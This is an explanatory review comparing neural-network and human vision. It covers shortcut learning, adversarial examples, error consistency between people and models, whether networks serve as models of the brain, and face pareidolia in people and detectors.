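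People also use backgrounds when an object is hard to make out, as in the experiments of Wischnewski and Peelen. But a person who can see a duck clearly will call it a duck even in a car park. The network's reliance on backgrounds does no harm while its images resemble the training data, but it causes errors under distribution shift, when the images a system is used on differ from those it was trained on.

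A much larger and more varied set of training images makes any one shortcut less reliable, so training rewards it less, but this does not remove the problem. On the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Comparative Vision Science*, researchers report that CLIP's accuracy on unusual images does not depend much on whether it has seen similar ones, but that models still need training images from a particular domain, such as sketches, to handle that domain well.

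### Background changes and scrambled pictures

*What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025), a review in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, describes two opposite ways in which shortcuts make networks differ from people. Networks often fail after changes that hardly affect people, such as a new background, different lighting or a few altered pixels. They can also succeed where people fail, such as when the patches of an image are shuffled into random order. The review concludes that networks have learned fairly simple cues that work extremely well on photographs from the internet but poorly on many other images that people find easy.

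The first half of this finding agrees with the Waterbirds results. The second half depends on the network and on how finely the researchers cut up the picture. Burgert and colleagues also cut photographs into tiles, shuffled the tiles, and showed the scrambled pictures to 20 people for 200 ms each. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy with a three-by-three grid but only 28% with a six-by-six grid. With the finer grid, people did best, keeping 76% of their accuracy, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe and 65% for a newer convolutional network.

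The two results can both be true. A network that reads small patches and adds up the evidence, like the one limited to 9 by 9 pixels, loses very little when the patches change places. Geirhos and colleagues showed that such a network can do well on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 apparently uses structures larger than one tile of the six by six grid, and shuffling breaks these up. People could still recognise an ear or a wheel within a tile about 37 pixels wide, and they had only 16 categories to choose from. Finer scrambling would presumably make people fail sooner than a patch-reading network. The evidence therefore supports saying that some networks tolerate scrambling better than people, but not that networks in general do.

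### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker usually computes which way to change each pixel value to make the wrong category more likely, and limits every change to a few brightness levels out of 256. In an altered photo of a dog, a person still sees the dog, perhaps with a little grain, but the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence.

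*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published in 2014, traced this to the number of inputs. The paper's argument begins with a classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If $x$ is the image, $w$ the weights and $\eta$ the attacker's change, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001, and the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by one brightness level and lowers every value with a negative weight by one. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add about 15, far more than the single point that separated "dog" from "wolf" in the earlier example of the dog photograph. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.04, which is why ordinary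 camera noise is mostly harmless. The effect of a calculated change grows in proportion to the number of values, even though each value still changes by only one level.

Deep networks are not simple sums, however, and the explanation assumes that they behave like one very close to an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that it does not hold. Networks behaved less like a simple sum in the direction an attacker chooses than in a random direction. The arithmetic shows that a large number of inputs is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but it does not fully explain what happens in real networks.

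Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the small changes alter patterns that really do predict the category. Take a task with two categories, which they write as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any number that one can compute from an image, such as how furry it is. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the category, and robust if that remains true after an attacker has made the worst small change $\delta$:

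$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images. Some useful features are not robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish them from robust ones, because both reduce the penalty.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether networks use visual cues that people don't notice. Its main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers took a picture of a dog, for example, picked a category at random, such as "cat", and altered the picture slightly until a trained network called it a cat. They then labelled it "cat". After they did this to the whole training set, most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered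 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Because the new labels were chosen at random, the network could only have learned this from the slight alterations, so they must contain information about the categories.

One objection is that the altered pictures might also contain traces of visible features for the new category. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering and relabeling every dog picture as the same wrong category, so that a network relying on visible features would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still got 43.7% of them right. The result also suggests why an image that fools one network often fools another, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile features. The researchers acknowledge that others have made adversarial examples that do not use such features, so this explanation covers only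 some cases. The question remains open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples instead to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

### Do the same changes affect people?

If fragile features are real properties of photographs, people might be slightly sensitive to them as well. An early test used more conspicuous images, which looked like television static or abstract collages. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often guess which label a machine had given to these pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed this a year later. In five experiments, agreement between people and networks depended on which images and answer options the researchers had chosen. When they controlled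 for these choices, agreement fell to near chance. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made changes to images as small as those that fool networks. In one experiment, people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks more likely to answer "cat" and the other to make "truck" more likely. With no time limit, people chose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck.

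When images were changed by at most two brightness levels out of 256, people picked the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is tiny, but it appeared across 389 participants and grew with larger changes. People's choices between the same two pictures shifted with the question, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted copy. They could still tell what the pictures showed, making few errors when asked to classify single images, even when the changes reached 16 levels.

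Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, but that networks give them far more weight. When people compared images altered to fool a transformer with images altered to fool a convolutional network, they more often judged the transformer's version to look like the target category. The transformer's alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, which suggests that people and networks agree most when the changes affect shape.

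Developers can make networks more resistant to attack through adversarial training, which means training them on images altered in the worst way an attacker could manage. Such networks also score higher on shape bias, which once seemed to bring them closer to human vision. In more recent tests, however, Doshi and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training kept raising shape bias but left the anagram score unchanged, and Kim and colleagues found that it did not increase a network's ability to use either clean shapes or clean textures.

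## Do machines make the same mistakes as people?

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy on a set of photographs and still get different ones wrong. One might fail on blurred pictures and the other on objects in odd positions. A machine that relies on different cues from people should fail on different images, so comparing their mistakes is another way to test whether they see alike. This matters when a person and a machine work together, because the second to check an image helps only by catching what the first missed.

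### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the usual measure, error consistency, which they adapted from a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to check whether raters agree. Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most images even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the formula removes the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

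$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose a person gets 90% of the images right and a network gets 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so we would expect them to agree on 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A kappa of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

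For observers of equal accuracy, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a kappa of 0.23 would result if one observer copied the other on 23% of the images and answered independently on the rest. When accuracies differ, kappa cannot reach 1. In the example, agreement is highest when the network also gets wrong every image the person gets wrong, but even then agreement is 90% and kappa is only 0.62. A machine that never errs has a kappa of 0 with everybody. A low kappa can therefore mean that the machine is much more or less accurate than people, so kappa is easiest to interpret when accuracies are similar.

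Early comparisons found that networks and people shared barely more mistakes than expected by chance. A larger comparison in 2021 tested 52 networks and 90 people on photographs with 17 kinds of distortion. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that even the best networks had only about half the kappa, a measure of agreement on errors beyond chance, with people that people had with one another. Klein and colleagues reanalysed those results by randomly resampling the images thousands of times and recalculating every score. The gap between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain because each network's range of plausible scores overlapped with its neighbours'. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, because even with 400 the uncertainty in a single kappa spans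 about 0.2.

### Silhouettes and odd ones out

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared 45 models with people on four tasks from Gestalt psychology, the study of how people group parts into wholes. Fifteen of the models were image encoders, seven were small open vision-language models, and 23 were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The images and human answers came from earlier studies.

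| Task | Images | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object from its black silhouette, with 16 choices | 80 | Ten people answered every image |
| Pick the odd colour out of three marks | 120 | Twenty people judged the colours |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | Known to reach a limit at 6 to 12 colours |
| Pick the odd object out of three photographs | 500 | Most common choice recorded |

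Only the silhouettes allowed a calculation of kappa, because it requires both a correct answer and individual people's responses. People named 71.9% of the silhouettes correctly, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Only four models, all of them also more accurate than people, reached that level. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy had a median kappa of 78% of the human level. This is a selection:

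| | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
| A vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 0.762 | 0.218 |

SigLIP's higher accuracy does not by itself explain its low kappa. Two observers with accuracies of 0.838 and 0.719 could reach a kappa of 0.66 if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. A newer model's mistakes are also not necessarily more like people's. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a much lower kappa.

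The ten people saw each silhouette only briefly, so "more accurate than people" here means more accurate than people at a glance. They also differed a great deal from one another, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 84% and kappa between pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. The models' scores are uncertain too, because there were only 80 images, and luck probably helped the top four of the 45 models. Athreya and Malladi describe the best models as level with people, not as more consistent than people are with one another. The evidence that most models fall short of the human level is much stronger than the evidence for the order of the top models.

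On the other tasks, models that behaved like people in one did not reliably do so in another. The rank correlation between tasks, which is 1 when two tasks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. With three photographs, GPT-5.5 came closest to people, matching their most common choice 56% of the time. People's own choices matched 86% of the time on a retest. Always picking the same position would have matched 39% of the time, and none of the open vision-language models did better than that. In the counting task, people stop being able to separate groups by colour somewhere between 6 and 12 colours, but no family of models showed a drop in accuracy tied to that range.

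### Harder images

Silhouettes are only one way to make a picture difficult. Researchers also blur photographs, lower their contrast, or add noise, but "blur level 5" and "noise level 5" need not be equally hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 65 such conditions from the 2021 data on one scale, based on how much each lowered people's accuracy. They converted each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 100%, and calculated

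$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean for distorted images} - \text{mean for clean images}}{\text{standard deviation for clean images}}$$

A score of −3 means that people did worse than they did on clean images, by three times the usual variation. The conditions fell into four groups: about as easy as clean images, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison because agreement between two guessers is not evidence of how they see.

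Which kinds of network made the most human-like errors depended on how hard the images were. On moderately hard images, convolutional networks and vision-language models were closer to people than vision transformers were, although the transformers were often more accurate on clean images. On very hard images, the transformers were about as close to people as the vision-language models, while the convolutional networks fell behind. With heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people was close to zero. One possible reason is that mild distortion leaves some texture intact, which people may also use, while severe distortion destroys the fine detail that convolutional networks rely on. Averaging over all levels of difficulty would hide this change in the ranking.

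In this study, one person's mistakes predicted another's much better than any network's did. This does not contradict the silhouette results, because Xu and colleagues tested older networks, such as ResNets and CLIP, and did not test the four commercial models that reached the human level.

### Which wrong answer

Kappa does not distinguish between wrong answers. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, kappa counts the image as agreement because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same label. On images with very low contrast, people agreed strongly about which pictures were unrecognisable but rarely chose the same wrong label.

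*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines whether observers mistake one category for another more often than the reverse. For example, an observer might call 10% of bears "dog" but only 4% of dogs "bear", a difference of 6 percentage points. With 16 categories, there are 120 pairs to check. The paper compares about 83,000 human answers to distorted photographs with answers from convolutional networks, many of them trained on distorted images.

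People's confusions were lopsided in 71.2% of the pairs, but only by 0.042 on average. The networks' confusions were lopsided in fewer pairs, 53.5%, but by 0.141 on average, more than three times as much. A network that cannot recognise an image tends to give one of a few default answers. These defaults also changed with the type of distortion much more than people's did. In simulations with accuracy held equal, strongly lopsided errors concentrated in a few categories preserved less information about the true category than weakly lopsided errors spread over many. For example, if a classifier answers "bottle" whenever it is unsure, that answer gives little information about what the picture shows.

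The result for strength is more convincing than the one for breadth. Caglar and colleagues counted a pair as lopsided if the two rates differed at all, so an observer who makes more mistakes or answers more questions tends to have more lopsided pairs. Individual people had fewer lopsided pairs than the group's combined answers did. But the average difference was between 0.024 and 0.043 for every individual, compared with 0.121 to 0.154 for ordinary networks and most of those trained on distortions.

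Training on specific distortions lowered the strength to 0.030, and training on mixtures of noise lowered it to 0.025. Both values are below the human one, but the networks' confusions were still less widespread than people's. In a separate test of 15 newer networks, those ranked most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP, still had far fewer lopsided pairs than people. A high kappa therefore shows that two observers tend to err on the same images, but not that they err in the same way.

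### Mistakes about distance

In all these tests, the answer is a category. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, instead had about 3,000 people estimate how far points in a photograph were from the camera. They used 652 outdoor driving scenes and 654 indoor scenes, with 16 points in each, and compared people's estimates with those of 69 programs that estimate depth from a single image. Laser scanners and depth cameras had recorded the true distances.

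People make systematic mistakes when they estimate distance, such as judging distant things to be closer than they are. To compare mistakes, Kubota and Fukiage used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two sets of estimates vary together after removing the variation that the true distances explain. The partial correlation between two groups of people was 0.94 for driving scenes and 0.96 for indoor scenes, so the groups made very similar mistakes. Each group's estimates were averages over several people, and two individuals would agree less.

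Most programs made some of the same mistakes as people, but far fewer of them. The most human-like programs had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate ones resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when their designs differed. A program's similarity to people outdoors was only weakly correlated with its similarity indoors (0.28). The silhouette study also found that human-like behaviour on one task does not carry over to another.

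### Are networks models of human vision?

If networks and people make different mistakes, it is less clear that networks can serve as scientific models of human vision. Some neuroscientists have called them the best models available, while many psychologists think they explain very little.

The case for networks as models of vision began with recordings from monkeys. Soon after the advances of 2012, Yamins and colleagues found that units in a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much like neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the area at the end of the ventral stream. Researchers measure the match by finding the weighted mix of network units that best reproduces each neuron's response to some images, then testing that mix on others. A network trained only to recognise objects predicted the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them, as Linsley, Feng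 and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. This suggested that IT is organised to recognise objects.

Studying networks has also led to new ideas about how people see. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that learned to judge depth from two images, one for each eye. To do this, it had to match points in one image with points in the other. The network worked mainly by suppressing false matches rather than looking for correct ones, and it reproduced several oddities of human depth perception that nobody had explained before.

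*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that good predictions prove little about how a system works. A digital clock can predict the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work differently inside. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers added a small patch of pixels to photographs, in a position that depended on the category, and networks learned to classify the pictures by the patch. The researchers then compared which images these networks treated as similar with which images drew similar responses from neurons in monkey IT. For certain positions of the patch, the networks matched the monkeys about as well as normal networks did. The researchers chose those positions to produce a match, so the experiment shows that a network can get a high score for the wrong reason, but not that ordinary networks do.

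Bowers and colleagues also question the data behind the scores. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the primate brain, then relied on three monkeys for its comparisons with IT. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of recordings from V1 and below 110th on another. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain responses fairly well. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models with controlled experiments that change one thing at a time, as the cat with elephant skin does. They also object that requiring models to accept photographs excludes psychological theories that explain many experimental results but were never built to process pictures.

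Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that some claims for networks were exaggerated and that networks still differ from human vision in important ways. But they argue that a theory that cannot take an image as input is hard to prove wrong, because it makes no prediction about any particular image. For many of the psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce, no other model that works on images succeeds either. Most of these networks learned only to label still photographs, so their failures on other tests are unsurprising. They add that networks once failed on distorted images but now match people on many of them, so present failures are weak evidence of what later networks will do.

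Wichmann and Geirhos's review takes a position between the two. It distinguishes a tool, which helps scientists do research, from a model, which is itself a theory of the thing under study. They consider networks excellent tools, and "promising" but "not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. In one experiment they cite, people were still right 50 to 60% of the time on noisy images where three networks did no better than guessing. Training networks on one kind of distortion made them better than people on that kind but hardly helped with others. Wichmann and Geirhos also propose a thought experiment in which someone collects images that people recognise easily and the network always gets wrong, and others that the network recognises and people do not. This would be impossible if people and the network recognised objects in the same way.

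The two sides largely agree on how networks behave but disagree about what a model is for. Bowers and colleagues think a model should explain experimental results, even if it cannot process a photograph. Wichmann and colleagues want a model to explain the results and process photographs too. Requiring a model to work on images seems reasonable for a theory of object recognition, but it does not answer the objection that a network can meet this requirement by the wrong means.

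Linsley and colleagues tested whether networks become better models of the brain simply by becoming more accurate. In the Brain-Score data, similarity to monkey IT rose with accuracy on ImageNet until accuracy reached about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, similarity fell as accuracy increased. The researchers found the same reversal in a second set of monkey recordings, using hundreds of networks from a standard software library. One network that beat people on a version of ImageNet in 2023 matched the recordings no better than a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, differences in size, design or training data did not explain which ones matched better.

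Bowers and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a falling score from a few monkeys is weak evidence of difference, just as a high score is weak evidence of similarity. The third test, however, used human volunteers, who marked the parts of photographs they thought mattered for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. Agreement again rose with accuracy and then dropped, as the more accurate networks made more use of things like backgrounds and watermarks. Kubota and Fukiage found a similar pattern in depth estimation.

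This weakens the hope that networks will become more human-like simply by getting better. But greater accuracy doesn't have to make them less human-like, because the four commercial models in the silhouette study were more accurate than people and as consistent with people as people are with each other. Linsley and colleagues also reversed the decline by training networks both to name the object and to use the parts of the image that people had marked. These networks matched monkey IT better and responded to adversarial changes more as people do. But the researchers trained them to use human-like cues, so their success cannot explain why people came to use those cues.

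## Why do people see faces in random patterns, and do machines?

Pareidolia means seeing a meaningful object, often a face, in a pattern that does not contain one, such as a plug socket, a cloud or a slice of burnt toast. People who see a face in a socket normally know that it is a socket. Pareidolia is the visual form of apophenia, the perception of patterns in random data. According to *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024), doctors first took pareidolia for an early symptom of psychosis, but it is common in healthy adults and infants.

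### A fast mistake

*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* describes two competing explanations for why people see faces in random patterns. People may study an ambiguous shape and decide that it could be a face, which would require attention and a direct look. Or the brain's fast face-detection system may respond by mistake, which would not require a direct look. The study found an advantage for the illusion away from the centre of gaze, which favours the second explanation.

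In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) used 32 photographs of objects with an illusory face, 32 of similar objects without one and 32 of human faces. Twenty people rated, from 0 to 10, how easily they could see a face in each. The average ratings were 6.3 for illusory faces, 0.7 for the similar objects and almost 10 for human faces.

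The researchers then showed each picture for 200 ms to 22 people while recording the magnetic fields from their brains, which track brain activity to the millisecond. The participants only had to say which way the picture was tilted, so they had no reason to look for faces. The researchers trained a program to identify the kind of picture from the recordings, then tested it on pictures left out of its training. It could distinguish illusory faces from the similar objects by 130 ms after a picture appeared, and did so best at about 160 ms, the same time as for real faces. At that point, the brain's response to a real face was closer to its response to an illusory face than to its response to a similar object. By about 250 ms, the response to illusory faces had become like the response to ordinary objects.

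Sixteen people saw the same pictures in a brain scanner, which locates activity precisely but is slow. Two regions that specialise in faces, the fusiform face area and the occipital face area, responded differently to objects with illusory faces than to similar objects without them, but regions that specialise in objects and scenes did not. Wardle and colleagues conclude that a fast detector responds to anything roughly face-like, and that slower processing corrects its mistakes.

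The correction does not remove the illusion, because people keep seeing the face in the socket for as long as they look at it. The recordings therefore show how the mistake begins better than they show what people experience afterwards. Stuart (2025) reports a similar order in people's answers. People reliably detected illusory faces at a glimpse, but with more viewing time the object's real identity dominated their answers.

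### Faces and letters in noise

A plug socket has two holes where eyes would be, but people also report faces in randomly generated pictures. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people white noise, which looks like the static on an old television. The viewers firmly believed they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another.

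Researchers can also use random pictures to work out what a person was looking for, with a method called reverse correlation. For each pixel, they check whether it tended to be darker in pictures where the person answered "yes" than in those where the person answered "no", and they map the results. If the map shows a dark S-shaped curve, the person said "yes" more often when chance had placed dark pixels along that curve. Because the pictures were random, the S must come from the viewer's expectation.

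Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, used the method on 699 students. The first 40 pictures were easy, and half of them contained a real face. The next 40 were harder, and after that every picture was pure noise, made of dark blobs in random positions, although nobody told the students. The students looked for faces in two experiments and for letters in the third. They reported a face in 32% and 36% of the noise pictures and a letter in 36%. Most were convinced that some of the pictures had contained a real face or letter.

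In a study by Liu and colleagues with the same kind of training, people reported faces in 34% of the noise pictures and letters in 38%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*. The right fusiform face area was more active when people saw an illusory face, and the more active it was, the stronger the illusion.

These percentages do not show how often people see faces in everyday noise. Rieth and colleagues told their students to answer "yes" about half the time, which would make anyone more willing to say it, and some of the answers were surely guesses. The maps are better evidence that the pictures influenced the answers. The map for letters showed dark patches near the centre, while the map for faces showed only scattered patches, more of them on the left. When the researchers drew an oval on every picture, the map showed eyes, a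 nose and a mouth. The students now knew where a face would be, so their answers depended on the same few places and the pattern emerged.

In *Superstitious Perception*, Laflamme and Enns (2019) asked people to detect a target in white noise, either by actively searching or by passively letting it appear. They gave a convolutional network the same task and set its threshold so that it raised false alarms as often as people did. When people were passive, their false alarms tended to come on pictures that by chance looked slightly more like the target, and the network's answers resembled theirs. When people searched actively, their false alarms had no such link to the picture. People therefore seem to "see" targets in noise because of both weak chance resemblances and their own expectations, and the network reproduced the first effect better than the second.

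### Why a good detector accepts false faces

A detector that must not miss a face has to respond to weak evidence, like the farmer with newborn lambs. If missing a predator's face is 99 times as bad as a needless glance, it is better to look up whenever the chance of a face is above 1%, even though most of those alarms will be false. *Face pareidolia and its neural mechanism* (2018), a review in a Chinese psychology journal, makes this argument about human faces, reasoning that the benefit of finding another person quickly far outweighs the harm of seeing a face in an object. The quick correction that Wardle and colleagues observed would make false alarms even less harmful.

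This account is plausible but hard to test. If it is right, other animals that need to spot faces should also see illusory ones, and the evidence on monkeys is mixed. Macaques spend longer looking at pictures with illusory faces, much as people do. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* recorded from face-responsive neurons in eight macaques, using both intact pictures and versions cut into quarters and shuffled, which keeps the parts but destroys the face. The neurons responded more to the parts of the object than to their face-like arrangement. A monkey might therefore stare at a socket because of its round holes, without seeing a face. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* interprets the more recent evidence as suggesting that face pareidolia is specific to humans.

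### Training a detector on animal faces

Researchers can choose whether a program is shown animals, which they can't do with a child. Hamilton and colleagues used this control to test whether the need to detect animal faces contributes to pareidolia. They searched a huge collection of web images for phrases such as "accidental faces", removed pictures of real people and animals, and had one person mark the illusory faces until they had 5,000 marked images. That person judged 47% of the faces to be accidental and the rest deliberate, and found 31% of the faces hard to spot.

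The detector was RetinaFace, a leading program for finding human faces in photographs. Its score was average precision, which combines how many of the faces a program finds with how many of its detections are correct. It is the average share of correct detections as the threshold falls and the program finds more and more of the faces. A perfect detector scores 100%. Hamilton and colleagues tested two versions, one built on a small network called MobileNet and one on ResNet-50, and trained each further on different kinds of face:

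| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

RetinaFace scores low in the first row because it was trained on photographs in which people had marked the human faces, and it was penalised for detecting a face anywhere else. This is not a fault, since developers usually want a program that reports only real faces. Comparing the rows shows what a detector has to learn before it responds to a socket as people do.

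Training on animal faces helped much more than training on extra human faces, while blurring the training pictures or adding noise to them made little difference. Hamilton and colleagues write that animal faces closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. That is right for the ResNet-50 version, whose score rose by 11.8 of a possible 23.5 points, but the MobileNet version gained only 6.9 of 24.1 points, less than a third.

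The result fits the idea that people see faces in things partly because they need to notice animals. It also fits a simpler explanation, that training on any more varied set of faces makes a detector count more things as faces. The experiment did not include another equally varied set, such as cartoon faces, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

One annotator's marks are weak evidence of what people in general see, so Villani and Maiello (2026), in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, checked some of them with seven more people. They used 25 pictures from each of the annotator's three levels of difficulty, plus 25 without an illusory face. People detected the "hard" faces less often and more slowly than the "easy" ones, and two RetinaFace detectors trained on illusory faces gave the hard ones lower confidence scores. The seven people also rated how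 face-like each picture was, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.70. This suggests that people largely agree on which things look like faces, though some see them more strongly than others.

### How much detail a random face needs

People see faces in clouds and wood grain but rarely in a blank wall or a gravel path. Hamilton and colleagues explain this with a model whose face template has four regions, for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth, each with its own kind of feature. The model detects a face if every region contains exactly one feature of its own kind and none of the other three.

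Features fall on the picture at random, as raindrops fall on paving stones. Let $r$ be the average number of features of one kind that land in one region. For random events of this sort, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly $n$ of them land there:

$$P(n) = \frac{r^n e^{-r}}{n!}$$

The probability of exactly one feature is therefore $r e^{-r}$, and the probability of none is $e^{-r}$. A region has to contain one feature of the right kind and none of each of the three wrong kinds. If the kinds are independent, the probabilities multiply:

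$$r e^{-r} \times e^{-r} \times e^{-r} \times e^{-r} = r e^{-4r}$$

All four regions have to pass, so the probability of a face is

$$P = \left(r e^{-4r}\right)^4 = r^4 e^{-16r}$$

(The general formula printed in *Seeing Faces in Things* drops one factor of $e^{-r}$ per region, but its result for four regions is correct.)

The factor $r^4$ grows with $r$, because more features make it likelier that the right ones are present. The factor $e^{-16r}$ shrinks, because more features also make it likelier that a wrong one spoils the face. To find where the two balance, take the logarithm, $4 \ln r - 16 r$, and set its slope to zero:

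$$\frac{4}{r} - 16 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{1}{4}$$

At that rate $P = (1/4)^4 \times e^{-4} \approx 0.0039 \times 0.0183$, or about 7 in 100,000. The probability falls away on both sides:

| Average features of each kind per region ($r$) | Faces per 100,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

If four kinds of feature each occur at a rate of 1/4 per region, a region contains one feature on average, which matches the template.

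Even a probability of seven in 100,000 could explain why people see faces so often, because it applies to only one position and one size of the template, and a viewer can find a face anywhere in a picture. With 10,000 possible positions and sizes, the average picture would contain 0.7 faces at this best rate.

The peak depends on the rule that wrong features prevent a pattern from looking like a face. If each region only needed at least one right feature, whatever else it contained, the probability would be $(1 - e^{-r})^4$, which keeps rising with $r$, and people would see the most faces in the busiest patterns. The rule is stricter than human perception, since a socket with two holes and a slot looks like a face even though it has no nose. Loosening the rule moderately would move the peak but not remove it.

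Hamilton and colleagues also built a model without features, which compares the whole picture with a template of a face. It treats a picture as a sum of patterns, from broad shading to fine grain. A picture with too few patterns can't closely resemble a face, but each added pattern has to match the template by chance, so a match becomes less likely when there are too many. This model also predicts the most faces at a middle level of detail.

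To test the prediction, the researchers made random noise pictures at nine levels of detail, from soft, broad blotches to fine grain. Fourteen people looked at 90 pictures three times each and typed how many faces they saw, from 0 to 9. The researchers asked them to count any human or animal face and told them there were no correct answers. People reported the most faces at an intermediate level of detail, and the peak was at or near the same level for everyone, including those who saw few faces overall. One participant, who reported trouble recognising people's faces, saw fewer faces in the noise than most but still had a peak.

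People reported fewer faces in the finest noise, but their response times dropped much less, which suggests they had not stopped trying. To check whether the grain was too fine for the eye to make out, two more people saw the pictures at half the size, which makes all the detail finer to the eye. The peak was similar, but two people are too few to settle the question.

Hamilton and colleagues then ran their further-trained detectors on 5,000 noise pictures and counted every detection with a confidence above 10%. The detectors also found the most faces at a middle level of detail. So did the Viola-Jones detector, a program from 2001 that compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles and has no neural network. Finding a peak in such different systems suggests that the statistics of random patterns cause it, not anything special about brains. Both models predict a peak, and nobody measured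 how many eye-like or mouth-like features the noise contained, so the experiment supports the general idea more than either model.

### What a model calls a patch of plain colour

A face detector can only report whether it finds a face, but a vision-language model can also classify the face. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested whether such classifications depend on the face. They cropped the illusory faces out of 4,536 of Hamilton and colleagues' pictures and asked six models to label each as a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or none of these. The original annotator had labelled the faces in a similar way and judged 3,408 of them to look like something other than a human.

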